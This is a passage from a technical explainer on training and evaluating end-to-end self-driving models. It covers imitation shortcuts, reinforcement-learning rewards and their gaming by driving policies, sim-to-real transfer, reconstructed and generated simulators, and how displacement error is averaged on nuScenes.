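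where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an error in each plan and $T$ is the number of plans. Real models sometimes recover, so the true figure lies in between. An open-loop test can't reveal the problem, because every plan starts from the human's path.

The copycat problem arises because most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model can usually predict the next few seconds well by assuming that the car will keep its present speed. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), from the research group KE:SAI, explains that such a model brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. It could also brake too late for the pedestrian behind the van, because in nearly every recorded frame of a similar street the right action was to keep going.

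*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a small network that relied on this shortcut with TransFuser, an established planner that uses cameras and lidar. The small network received only data about the car itself, with no view of the road, and left the drivable area in 22% of scenes. It still scored 64.0 out of 100 on the second version of NAVSIM, compared with 76.7 for TransFuser.

Developers often give a planner a few target points to mark the route ahead, and models can use these as another shortcut. Steering towards a point is easier than interpreting an image, and models do it even when the point lies off the road.

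Copying a simulated expert instead of a human creates a different problem, because the expert may know too much. KE:SAI's *Talks* describes a project called LEAD, which studied experts that receive exact information from the simulator, known as privileged input. Such an expert brakes for a pedestrian who is still completely hidden behind a van. The student model's cameras show only the van, so it has to learn to brake for no visible reason. When the LEAD team limited the expert to what the student could see and supplied more closely spaced route points, traffic infractions fell sharply.

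### A recipe that holds back the shortcuts

In November 2026 KE:SAI released a driving model together with its code, data and training procedure. The model has 68 million parameters and no language. It takes in the current image from the front camera, another from one second earlier, and the car's speed. It can also use route points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. The training data are about 1,800 hours of public recordings, most of them from NVIDIA. Training has three stages:

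1. **Perception.** The network learns to draw a top-down map of the scene and boxes around objects. It receives neither the car's speed nor any route points, so it has to interpret the images.
2. **Planning without route points.** KE:SAI attaches a planner, gives it the car's speed and trains it to reproduce human paths. At a fork, nothing tells the planner which way the driver will go.
3. **Planning with route points.** KE:SAI freezes the perception network and adds the route points, but hides each one with a probability of 91%. Since $0.91^3 \approx 0.75$, three-quarters of the training examples contain no route points at all.

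KE:SAI attributes the model's performance to four elements. With the same amount of computation, the three-stage model drove better than a version that had route points from the start. Hiding most of the points limits them to a hint at ambiguous places such as forks, so the planner still has to use the images of the road. The earlier image shows how other road users are moving. With only one image, the planner would have to infer all movement from the car's own speed, which encourages copying.

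The fourth element is flow matching, which lets the planner choose one branch of a fork instead of averaging the two and driving between the lanes.

The recipe reduces the copycat problem but can't rule it out, because the planner still receives the car's speed from the second stage onwards. One way to check would be to give the finished model a false speed while the car ahead is braking and measure how much its plan changes.

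Training takes less than a day on a single machine with eight H100 chips. KE:SAI reports that the same weights perform on a par with the best published imitation-only models on six benchmarks. In closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, the model finished ahead of Alpamayo 1 (the public release of Alpamayo-R1) and Alpamayo 1.5, which each have about ten billion parameters, nearly 150 times as many as this model. Alpamayo 1 also learned from 80,000 hours of selected driving, about 44 times as much as this model did.

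A driving model can therefore beat these two VLAs in AlpaSim without being large or using language, so a larger model with written reasoning does not necessarily drive better. The result doesn't show that size and language are useless, because the models also differ in their data, cameras and training. KE:SAI's data included about seven hours from AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have helped a little. An average over many scenarios is also weak evidence about the rare ones for which developers most want a VLM.

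### Scoring the model's own attempts

Imitation learning treats the path a human drove as the only right answer for each scene. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, so a safe path can score highly even if no human drove it.

In the fourth training stage of *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, the Qwen team freezes the VLM and trains only the Planning Expert, which turns random noise into a path in ten steps. For each scene, the VLM writes eight reasoning traces and the expert plans one path from each. All eight paths start from the same noise, and the team adds small random shifts during the last three steps. These shifts bend or stretch the path smoothly, because moving each waypoint independently would only make it jittery. A typical shift is 1.7 metres lengthwise and 0.26 metres sideways.

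The reward depends on where the scene comes from. For NAVSIM scenes it is mainly the benchmark's own score (PDMS), for Waymo's recordings it is mainly the score based on human ratings, and for NVIDIA's recordings it depends on the distance from the human path. All three rewards also include a distance term.

Training then compares each path with the others in its group. The advantage of path $i$ is

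$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\bar R$ is the group's average and $\sigma_R$ is the group's standard deviation. The comparison replaces a second network that would otherwise have to estimate how well a typical path does.

Take a group of four paths for the pedestrian and the van. Two of them slow down, let the pedestrian cross and continue, and earn 0.92 each. Another stops and stays put after the road has cleared, and earns 0.58. The last one hits the pedestrian and earns 0. The average is 0.605 and the standard deviation is 0.376, so

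$$A = \frac{0.92-0.605}{0.376},\ \frac{0.58-0.605}{0.376},\ \frac{0-0.605}{0.376},\ \frac{0.92-0.605}{0.376} \approx 0.84,\ -0.07,\ -1.61,\ 0.84.$$

Training makes the random shifts that led to the two good paths more likely, and those that led to the collision much less likely. It hardly changes the likelihood of the shifts that led to the needless stop, because that path's score is close to the group's average.

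A path's advantage depends on the other paths in its group. Stopping and staying put has an advantage of 1.73 if the other three paths all hit the pedestrian, but −1.73 if they all earn 0.92. If all four paths earn the same reward, even zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the scene. A model that often crashes will therefore first learn to stop, and will learn to move off again only once some of its attempts do so safely.

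Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates trivial differences in reward. Rewards of 0.92, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.90 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so a slightly smoother path gets more credit than the two paths that avoided the pedestrian in the example. This bias held back NoRD, the model without reasoning traces, until Rawal and colleagues changed the algorithm.

The table shows the Qwen model's results before and after this stage.

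| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM score, out of 100 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| Human-rating score on Waymo scenes used for the reward, out of 10 | 7.95 | 8.45 |
| Human-rating score on other Waymo scenes, out of 10 | 7.78 | 7.91 |
| AlpaSim: left the road | 24% | 12% |
| AlpaSim: close encounters, all | 38% | 41% |
| AlpaSim: close encounters, car at fault | 12% | 11% |
| AlpaSim: progress | 54% | 48% |

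The most convincing gain is that the car left the road half as often across 916 scenarios in a simulator that didn't supply the training reward. The number of close encounters hardly changed, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The car also made less progress, which the Qwen team describes as a shift towards safer but more conservative driving.

Choosing harder training scenes may help more. KE:SAI reports that reinforcement learning in reconstructions of dangerous situations reduced collisions by 45%, and that achieving the same improvement through pretraining would have taken 14 times as much pretraining data.

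### Learning without human paths

DriveZero, from Xiaomi's car division, uses no human driving paths in training. Trial and error is slow for a camera model because the simulator has to render new images at every step. The team therefore trained a small teacher model that needs no images, then trained a camera model to copy it.

The teacher, DriveRL, has 5.7 million parameters and takes in privileged input (the exact positions of nearby road users, the map and the state of the traffic lights). It started from random weights and trained in simulated worlds built from 922,703 scenes in nuPlan's recordings. In half of these worlds, the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements, and in the other half, the vehicles followed simple rules for keeping their distance. The simulator sometimes made the car in front brake hard, because that is rare in the recordings. Training ran 196,608 worlds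 at once for about 21 hours and covered up to 330 years of simulated driving.

At each step the teacher's reward is

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} -p & \text{if the car hits something or leaves the road,} \\ b + \dfrac{q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5 q_6}{110} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The penalty $p$ is 1 for a collision and at least 2 for leaving the road, depending on speed. Either event also ends the run, which otherwise lasts 110 steps. The bonus $b$ is 0.5 when the car first reaches its goal and 0 at every other step. The six scores $q_1$ to $q_6$ lie between 0 and 1 and cover matters such as comfort, speed and time to collision. Because the formula multiplies them, a zero on any score makes the product zero, so the teacher can't make up for tailgating by driving smoothly.

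The teacher averaged 93.01 out of 100 in closed-loop tests on nuPlan. It reached 93.57 with a search that simulates 64 possible actions for one second each and switches from the default only if another looks clearly better. *DriveZero* reports that this exceeds the scores for replaying what the human driver did. The table averages its results over the three sets of test scenes.

| Surrounding traffic | Replayed human driver | Teacher with search |
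|---|---|---|
| Repeats the recording | 91.2 | 94.2 |
| Reacts to the car | 75.0 | 92.9 |
| Average | 83.1 | 93.6 |

The overall margin of more than ten points is misleading because the replayed human car can't respond when traffic reacts and departs from the recording, so it may hit vehicles that a real driver would have avoided. The three-point margin with recorded traffic is a fairer comparison, but it shows only that the teacher scores better on nuPlan's criteria, which resemble its reward.

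The teacher can't drive from camera images, so the team trained a student model that can, using about 100,000 recorded scenes. In each scene, the teacher plans a four-second path and the student proposes 64. Training corrects only the proposal closest to the teacher's path, so the others can represent different manoeuvres. A separate part of the student predicts how NAVSIM would score each proposal, and the car follows the one with the highest predicted score. The student scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as the human drivers. When another 237,000 simulated scenes were added to its training, it scored 95.3.

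In an experiment with a smaller version, the student scored 93.92 when it learned from human paths and 93.61 when it learned from the teacher's paths for the same routes, so copying the teacher worked no better than copying people. The score rose to 94.41 when the team also had the teacher drive each scene towards other destinations. A human recording can't provide those extra paths, because the driver went only one way. The differences are small, but they suggest that the teacher helps mainly by supplying more examples.

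DriveZero also still depends on recordings of human driving for its scenes, much of its traffic and, during the teacher's training, its goals. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues instead train planners entirely on synthetic data in maps from the CARLA simulator, with copies of the planner driving the other cars. They report that these planners match DriveZero's benchmark performance.

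The LEAD project's warning about privileged experts may also apply to DriveZero. If the teacher slows for someone the cameras can't see, the student is trained on an example in which its images show no reason to slow.

### High rewards for bad driving

A reward measures only part of good driving, so a model can earn a high reward while driving badly, most simply by being too cautious. The Qwen team tested a 15-billion-parameter model called DriveWAM in AlpaSim and found that it often stood still or moved forward only briefly. It caused close encounters in only 5% of scenarios, and its at-fault score of 0.53 was better than Qwen-Drive-1.0's 0.37. That score divides the distance travelled by the number of events the car caused, so a car that barely moves can score well if it causes very few. But DriveWAM's progress was only 35%, and it had a close encounter of some kind in 56% of scenarios,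 because a stationary car is a hazard to the traffic behind. A reward based on the at-fault score would have encouraged this caution, whatever its cause. An assessor can detect the problem by checking progress and all close encounters alongside the at-fault figures.

Rewards can also encourage aggressive driving. Li and colleagues note that the highest-scoring paths are often at the edge of what is safe, since a path that gets further scores higher. When they set their planner to produce high-reward paths, it produced paths that made more progress but were less safe. They improved it by giving it separate safety information for each moment of the path and by adding slight noise to the progress scores in training.

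In *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add the logarithms of a path's scores so that progress cannot make up for a collision. Suppose a path scores 0.01 for avoiding collisions and 1 for everything else. The plain average of 0.01 and 1 is about 0.5, which looks mediocre but acceptable. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6 and that of 1 is 0, so when the logarithms are added, a perfect score elsewhere does not offset the danger.

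Neither method helps with behaviour that the reward omits, such as obeying traffic lights. nuPlan's score doesn't count red-light violations, and neither did the reward for the DriveZero teacher that averaged 93.57. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi's team added a reward for obeying red lights. Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. A developer who chose between the two versions by their nuPlan scores would therefore pick the one that runs more red lights. An assessor should ask for the full reward function and measure at least one important behaviour that the function omits.

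A model can also fit the benchmark instead of learning to drive better. Qwen-Drive-1.0's human-rating score rose by 0.50 on the Waymo scenes that supplied its training rewards, but by only 0.13 on other scenes. Its average distance from the recorded path over five seconds fell from 2.31 to 1.27 metres on the training scenes and was almost unchanged on the others (2.65 and 2.67). The model had evidently learned a lot about the training scenes. Its human-rating score on them, 8.45, is higher than the human drivers' 8.13, but *Qwen-Drive-1.0* rightly warns against concluding that the model drives better than humans.

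The same caution applies to DriveZero's 95.3 on NAVSIM. The student chose its paths by predicting NAVSIM's score, whereas the human drivers it beat were not trying to maximize that score. A better test is HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that DriveZero was not specially trained for. DriveZero scored 46.6 there, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier model, so some of the improvement carries over. Its average route completion was only 54.5%.

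Changing the obstacles can also reveal that a model has overfitted to its tests. KE:SAI describes Fail2Drive, a set of 100 paired routes in CARLA that introduces objects and situations absent from training. Several leading models, including SimLingo, had memorised how to get round familiar obstacles and did not respond to new ones. In the pedestrian example, an assessor could replace the van with a horsebox or a skip. A model that has learned that people may step out from behind large objects should still slow down.

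Public benchmarks can make it harder to fit a model to the test by keeping their test scenes secret. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes a challenge in AlpaSim that does this and evaluates every model under the same rules. A team can still fit the test, though more slowly, by submitting many versions and keeping the one that scores highest. The organisers can reduce this by limiting submissions and occasionally replacing the scenes.

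## Moving a policy from simulation to the road

Trial and error on public roads would be dangerous, so reinforcement learning for driving takes place mostly in simulation. This produces a policy, a trained network that chooses the car's actions. The policy often drives worse in a real car than in simulation, and this drop in performance is known as the simulation-to-road gap. It comes mainly from differences in what the car sees and how it responds to commands.

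### What the car sees and how it responds

The CARLA simulator can give a policy a perfect top-down map that includes even a pedestrian hidden behind a van. A real car has to build its map from sensors that miss things. Policies that learn from CARLA's camera images don't need the perfect map, but those images are rendered from hand-made 3D models and look different from real ones. *REAP* (2026), which describes a policy for automated parking, identifies this visual difference as an obstacle to direct transfer.

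Steering shows how the response to commands can differ. Suppose the policy wants to follow a bend with a radius of 20 metres, which is a curvature $\kappa$ of 0.05 per metre. In a simple model of a car, the front wheels must turn by

$$\delta = \arctan(L\kappa),$$

where $L$ is the distance between the axles. CARLA's default car has an $L$ of 2.875 metres and needs 8.2 degrees. A policy trained on that car expresses this as a fraction of its maximum steering angle of 70 degrees, or 0.117. A Ford E-Transit van has a maximum of 38.5 degrees, so the same command turns its wheels by only 4.5 degrees. With the van's longer $L$ of 3.67 metres, it follows a bend with a radius of 47 metres and runs wide.

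The two parts of the gap make each other worse. An unfamiliar view leads to a poor command, the vehicle carries out that command inaccurately, and the next view is even less familiar.

Developers have three main ways to move a policy from simulation to the road. They can convert real sensor data and commands into the forms used in simulation, which requires no real training data. They can pretrain the policy in a simulator and fine-tune it on real driving logs. Or they can rebuild the simulator from real drives, so the policy trains on realistic views from the start.

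### Sim2Real-AD: from CARLA to a Ford van

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a policy trained entirely in CARLA to drive a Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin. The policy takes in a top-down grid with 14 layers (one each for road, vehicles, pedestrians and so on), the next 15 points on its route, and the vehicle's speed, steering and throttle. It receives no camera images directly.

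In DriveVLM-RL, two VLMs score the policy's driving during training. One compares the scene with phrases describing a clear road and a collision. When a detector finds something critical, the other, larger VLM chooses a description such as "A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead", which lowers the reward for driving on. The trained policy runs without either VLM and takes 2 milliseconds per decision. The complete onboard pipeline takes about 27 milliseconds.

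The camera-to-BEV bridge replaces CARLA's perfect grid. A pretrained network labels each pixel of the front-camera image, and a geometric formula projects the labels onto the ground. The formula assumes that the ground is flat and that everything in the image touches it. This is simpler than the learned conversions that BEVFormer and similar models use, and it needs no training, but it fails badly for partly hidden objects. Suppose a pedestrian stands 10 metres away and a parked car hides everything below 0.8 metres. The camera is 1.7 metres above the ground, so the line of sight through the lowest visible point reaches the ground at

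$$10 \times \frac{1.7}{1.7-0.8} = 18.9 \text{ metres}.$$

A projection from that point would place the pedestrian almost nine metres too far away.

The team compared the bridge's output with CARLA's exact grid on 200 frames. The road areas overlapped by only 35%, mainly because the bridge labelled too much of the grid as road. The overlap was below 1% for vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and traffic lights.

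In the command-mapping layer, a controller calibrated to the van's response converts the policy's desired curvature and speed into steering, throttle and braking. Calibration takes about half an hour, including measuring the camera's position and testing how the van accelerates. A different vehicle would need new measurements but not a new policy.

Training has two stages because changing the view and the commands together made learning unstable. The policy first trains for a million steps with the new commands and CARLA's exact grid. It then trains for another 500,000 steps on the degraded grid that the bridge produces from CARLA's simulated camera images.

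The table shows how each change affected the policy on ten routes in CARLA. The last column converts the success rates into runs out of 30.

| Version | View | Success rate | Collisions per route | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Exact grid | 0.57 | 0.20 | 17 |
| With command mapping | Exact grid | 0.37 | 0.30 | 11 |
| Full system | Grid from camera | 0.27 | 0.30 | 8 |
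| Original policy, not adapted | Grid from camera | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6 |

The full system's success rate was less than half the original. Huang and colleagues describe the rise from 0.20 to 0.27 as a 35% gain from adapting the policy, but it is only two extra successes in 30 runs and could easily be due to chance. The adapted policy also collided slightly more often. Its clearest practical advantage is that its outputs can control the van, whereas the original policy's commands work only for the simulated car.

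Of the full system's 22 failures, 13 were red-light violations and nine were collisions. That fits the bridge's poor record with traffic lights.

### Why the van did better on the road

The team tested the van on 23 December 2025 in three scenarios: following another vehicle, passing a static obstacle, and stopping at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian near the crossing. For comparison, the team put a second policy, VLM-RL, through the same process. Its training reward used only fixed phrases, without the larger VLM that describes hazards. Each policy made 20 attempts at each scenario. A trial failed if the safety driver had to intervene or the van didn't finish in time.

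| Scenario | DriveVLM-RL | 95% range | VLM-RL | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 14 of 20 | 48–85% |
| Static obstacle | 16 of 20 | 58–92% | 5 of 20 | 11–47% |
| Stop sign | 15 of 20 | 53–89% | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 75–90% of its road trials but only 27% of its simulated runs. The road trials were much easier, so the higher success rate doesn't show that the policy drives better in the real world. Each road trial presented one problem at a site with straight or gently curving roads, while the simulated routes had 20 cars, 20 motorcycles, 20 bicycles and 20 pedestrians. No road trial tested traffic lights, which caused most of the failures in simulation.

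A safety layer also limited the van to 15 km/h. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the van needs 1.7 metres to stop from 15 km/h and 9.5 metres from 35 km/h, the highest speed the policy can request. At low speed, an obstacle matters only when it is close, where the camera-based grid is most reliable. The cap may have mattered less than these distances suggest, though, because the simulated car averaged only about 14 km/h.

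The ranges in the table are Wilson intervals, which estimate the true success rates that could plausibly have produced each result. For a success rate $p$ in $n$ trials, the limits are

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% range. With 15 successes in 20 trials, this is $(0.846 \pm 0.213)/1.192$, or 53% to 89%. Even 20 successes out of 20 would have been compatible with a true failure rate of about one in six. The formula also assumes independent trials under the same conditions, so it says nothing about how the van would perform on another day, in the rain or at a different junction.

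The differences between the policies at the obstacle and the stop sign are too large to be explained by chance variation between trials, but the difference in following could be chance. Huang and colleagues attribute the differences to the reward alone. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they transferred only one trained policy for each reward, and two training runs with the same reward can produce different policies. The differences would have been hard to predict from the simulation, where VLM-RL succeeded in six of 30 runs and DriveVLM-RL in eight.

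It is also unclear how DriveVLM-RL stopped for pedestrians. *Sim2Real-AD* describes the reward model identifying a pedestrian and triggering early braking, but during the road trials that model ran only as a diagnostic and did not influence the van. The policy had to react to its top-down grid, which in CARLA barely showed where pedestrians were. When the team replayed camera frames from the stop-sign site, the policy lowered its requested speed only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h in frames with a hazard. The team says replayed frames are only a rough guide to live driving. The safety layer may also have helped, because it could brake for anything within a set distance. But both policies had this layer, so it can't explain why one did so much better.

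### New streets are a separate problem

The policy trained in one CARLA town, and its success rate fell to between 0 and 0.10 in four others. The original version with a perfect grid did no better. Huang and colleagues treat unfamiliar road layouts and traffic as a separate gap that their bridges do not address. The road trials therefore show that a policy can cope with a real camera and a real van on simple roads, but not that it can drive around a city it hasn't seen.

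*Sim2Real-AD* also presents a mathematical guarantee that limits how much reward the policy can lose on the road. One term covers the remaining difference $\delta$ between simulated and real views:

$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and $\gamma$, which sets how much future rewards count, is 0.98, so the term equals $5{,}000\,R_{\max}\,\delta$. Total reward can range only from $-50R_{\max}$ to $50R_{\max}$, so once the views differ by more than 2%, the guarantee does not rule out even the worst possible result. The guarantee is useful as a list of what can go wrong, but it does not assure safety in practice.

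### DriveMind and other policies with VLM rewards

DriveVLM-RL is one of several methods that use a VLM to evaluate a policy that drives from a top-down view. This lets engineers describe good driving in words instead of writing a formula for every situation. VLM-RL introduced the comparison between a phrase describing good driving and one describing bad driving, and *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) made the phrases change with the scene.

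DriveMind turns the top-down picture and each phrase into lists of numbers, then scores how closely the picture matches each phrase. The reward is half the score for an "ideal" phrase, such as one saying that no collisions occur, minus half the score for a phrase describing the present danger. If the scores are 0.30 and 0.22, the reward is 0.04. When the scene looks unlike recent ones, a second VLM writes new phrases for it.

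Language is only part of the reward, which also multiplies scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability, much as the reward for DriveZero's teacher does. Without this product, the policy barely moved and never completed a route safely. Without the comparison of phrases, it succeeded 67% of the time, against 97% for the full method. The VLM therefore improved a policy whose reward already included conventional driving rules.

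*DriveMind*'s 97% result comes from the same CARLA town that Huang and colleagues used, but the two papers' scores aren't comparable. VLM-RL succeeded 93% of the time in *DriveMind*'s tests and 40% in *Sim2Real-AD*'s, which had denser and more varied traffic. *DriveMind*'s four-point lead over VLM-RL is also small compared with the variation between training runs.

Unlike Sim2Real-AD, DriveMind has not moved from simulation to a real car. Wasif and colleagues converted 10,000 dash-cam frames into top-down images and compared the images' reward scores with those from CARLA. The average fell slightly, from 0.130 in CARLA to 0.118 on the real images, which they take as a sign that the reward transfers. However, the share of frames with a negative reward rose from 12.0% to 22.6%. The test also involved no driving, so similar reward scores do not show that the policy would avoid hitting a parked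 car.

### Matching a real car to a virtual one

*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment* (Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues, 2025) addressed only how the car responds to commands. A policy first learned to follow paths in a simple simulator that does not model tyres, load or road surface. A second network then learned to copy that policy, but it predicts four seconds of steering and acceleration instead of a single command.

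On the road, the computer runs a virtual car that behaves exactly as in the simulator. The real car follows a point a tenth of a second behind it. One controller corrects the steering, and another sets the acceleration:

$$a_{\text{real}} = a_{\text{virtual}} + 1.5\,\Delta s + 1.0\,\Delta v,$$

where $\Delta s$ is how far the real car is behind its target point in metres and $\Delta v$ is how much slower it is in metres per second. If it is 0.2 metres behind and 0.1 metres per second too slow, it adds 0.4 metres per second squared to the virtual car's acceleration. If the real car falls too far behind, the virtual car waits for one step. If the real car gets ahead, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

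The team tested this on a 1.9-kilometre route at a closed site, at up to about 40 km/h. On average, the real car was 6.8 centimetres from its target along the path and 2.9 centimetres to the side. The largest errors, 50 and 18.5 centimetres, occurred as the car started moving.

These results are good evidence that a policy trained in a very simple simulator can control a real car's movement precisely in normal conditions. They don't show that the policy makes good decisions, because the car followed a path that a person had already driven and used precise satellite positioning to locate itself. Steinecker and colleagues also suggest that the method copes with changes in tyres, friction and weather, but one test on a paved surface doesn't establish this. They acknowledge that it may fail when the car skids. In the pedestrian example, the real car might stop following the virtual one when it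 brakes hard on the wet street.

Developers can instead adjust the simulator to match the vehicle. Amano and Azumi (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility*, did this for an electric wheelchair. They recorded real manoeuvres, replayed the same commands in simulation and searched for simulator settings that reproduced the real paths. The simulator's error fell from 0.853 to 0.111 metres on a figure-of-eight not used in the search. A policy trained in the simulator then steered the real wheelchair around a cardboard box in a corridor without further training.

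One fitted setting, resistance to sideways slip at the rear wheels, rose from 1 to almost 35. Amano and Azumi warn that such values are corrections to the simulator, not measurements of the wheelchair. A correction that works indoors may therefore be wrong on wet pavement, and driving a car at 40 km/h would be a much harder test of it than driving a wheelchair.

### Starting in simulation and finishing on real logs

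A policy could also learn basic driving in simulation and then adapt to real images and human behaviour using recorded drives. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker and less direct than for the other two routes. DriveZero used a similar approach, in which a camera-based student learned from a simulator-trained teacher on real recordings, but its benchmark scores don't show how it would drive a real car.

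Fine-tuning on logs can also undo some of what the policy learned in simulation. It may forget how to recover from mistakes if the logs come only from careful human drivers, who rarely make any. A fair test would compare the policy before and after fine-tuning in the same car, and include some deliberately bad starting positions. Huang and colleagues suggest adding a few real drives by the policy itself to the last stage of training, which would at least expose it to the consequences of its own errors.

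### Practising inside reconstructed drives

3D Gaussian splatting turns a recorded drive into a scene that a camera can view from new positions. The method represents the street as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. A simulated car can then leave the recorded path and still receive realistic images, provided it doesn't go too far.

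*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a driving model by reinforcement learning. The model first learned from 2,000 hours of human driving. The team then reconstructed 4,305 risky clips from dense traffic and used 3,968 of them to train the model by trial and error. Here the model alternated between learning from its own attempts and learning from human examples. The reward penalised collisions and large departures from the human driver's path.

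| Practice during the last stage | Collision rate | Collisions in 337 test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 0.229 | 77 |
| Own attempts only | 0.143 | 48 |
| Two steps of own attempts to one of human examples | 0.137 | 46 |
| Four to one | 0.089 | 30 |
| Eight to one | 0.125 | 42 |

All the versions trained with trial and error had far fewer collisions than the one trained only to copy people. The size of the best result is less certain, because the team compared the ratios on the same 337 scenes it used for its headline figure. The four-to-one version may have done best partly by chance.

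A serious weakness of RAD's simulator is that other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. If the model brakes for the pedestrian earlier than the human driver did, the car behind doesn't react and may hit the model's car. RAD's training responds to a collision from behind by making acceleration more likely, so in this case it could discourage sensible braking. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the lack of reactions and also say that the simulator renders pedestrians, poorly lit scenes and previously unseen angles badly, although these are the conditions in which a driving model most needs practice.

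Rendering images is slow too. *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids rendering by shifting and rotating the recorded bird's-eye-view features to match the car's new position. One network proposes paths and another learns by trial and error to rank them. RAD-2 collided in 23.4% of 512 risky clips, compared with 53.3% for a similar planner trained only by imitation.

Shifting a grid can't reveal anything the original cameras missed. If the car moves sideways to see past a van, the grid will still lack the pedestrian behind it. It is therefore reassuring that RAD-2 also outperformed the imitation-only planner in reconstructed scenes with rendered images, where the team trained the ranking network as well. RAD-2 collided in 25.0% of 256 clips there, and the imitation-only planner in 50.9%. The original RAD collided in 28.1%, only about eight clips more than RAD-2, so these results don't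 clearly show which of the two collides less often.

### Practising inside generated worlds

A driving world model generates video of what the car would see after each action. It can create situations that nobody has recorded and show other road users reacting to the car. But the video can also break the laws of physics. If vehicles sometimes vanish when the car drives towards them, a policy trained in the model may learn that it doesn't need to brake.

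*BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model designed to make traffic behave more plausibly. From one camera image, the model generates a video from the driver's viewpoint and a simple top-down video of the same scene, exchanging information between the two at every step. The top-down video makes it easier to keep track of vehicles that overlap in the camera's view, while the driver's view preserves details such as traffic lights. An earlier NVIDIA model, OmniDreams, normally takes the movements of other vehicles from a recording, so those vehicles cannot respond.

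Twenty-five people compared videos in which the car did something different from the recorded driver. They judged the traffic more realistic in BirdDreams's video in 57% of comparisons and in the video from an adapted OmniDreams in 24%, and rated the rest as ties. They noted a missing reaction in BirdDreams's video in 11% of comparisons, but the true share of videos with missing reactions may be higher because they listed faults only in the video they had rejected.

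BirdDreams also doesn't follow the car's requested path very precisely. On NVIDIA's recordings, the path in the generated video was on average 3.83 metres from the requested one, compared with 5.88 metres for a version of OmniDreams. Some of this error may come from the software that estimates the path from the video. But 3.83 metres is more than the width of a typical lane. A policy can't learn precise steering if the simulator often shows it the result of a different movement. Seo and colleagues evaluated BirdDreams as a video generator and did not train a driving policy inside it.

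Waymo describes its World Model as an adaptation of Genie 3, a general-purpose generator of interactive worlds. The model produces camera and lidar data, and developers can control it through driving actions, scene layouts or text. Waymo considers simulation in which other traffic reacts to the car essential for reinforcement learning and for finding rare events before its cars encounter them. This is a good argument for the method, but we can't tell from the company's driverless miles how much it contributed.

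### Which gains have reached the road

Of these projects, Sim2Real-AD has the most detailed published comparison of policies in a real vehicle, but it compares policies trained with two different rewards, not a simulator-trained policy with an ordinary one. RAD's lower collision rate was measured in simulation. Gao and colleagues report that RAD-2 improved smoothness and "perceived safety" in real city traffic, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it reduced collisions or interventions. NVIDIA's reported gain for Alpamayo 2 Edge isn't a measured reduction in crashes either.

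A direct test would compare how often a safety driver intervenes before and after the policy is trained in the simulator, using the same car on the same roads in similar conditions. Suppose the original policy needs one intervention every 100 kilometres and training halves that rate. After 2,400 kilometres with each version, the expected counts are 24 and 12. The difference of 12 has a standard error of $\sqrt{24+12} = 6$, which makes it just large enough to be fairly convincing. One test car could drive that far in a few weeks, so the companies that already run these simulators could easily do this test.

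## Scoring planned paths on recorded drives

Comparing two models on real roads requires a car, a safety driver and weeks of driving. In most published comparisons, researchers instead give each model the sensor data from a recorded drive and score the path it plans. This is cheap, and everyone can use the same scenes, but some of the most widely quoted scores are poor measures of safety.

### Distance and collisions on nuScenes

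Displacement error is the distance between a planned waypoint and the place where the human driver's car was at the same moment:

$$e_t = \sqrt{(x_t - x_t^*)^2 + (y_t - y_t^*)^2},$$

where $(x_t, y_t)$ is the planned position $t$ seconds ahead and $(x_t^*, y_t^*)$ is the recorded one. Many papers call it L2 error. Open-loop collision rate measures how often the car would overlap another road user if it followed the plan while everyone else repeated their recorded movements.

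Displacement error measures how far a planned path is from the human driver's path, regardless of direction. If the driver passed the van with a metre to spare, a path half a metre further from the van and a path half a metre closer to it have the same error, although only the closer path might hit the pedestrian.

Papers also average these measures in two different ways. On nuScenes, a path usually has six waypoints, half a second apart. UniAD's code takes the errors at exactly one, two and three seconds and averages those three numbers. The code for VAD and an earlier planner, ST-P3, first averages all the errors up to each of those times, as *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out. Suppose the six errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 metres. UniAD's convention gives

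$$\frac{0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2}{3} = 0.67 \text{ metres},$$

while ST-P3's gives

$$\frac{0.15 + 0.325 + 0.567}{3} = 0.35 \text{ metres}.$$

The same path therefore looks almost twice as accurate under ST-P3's convention.

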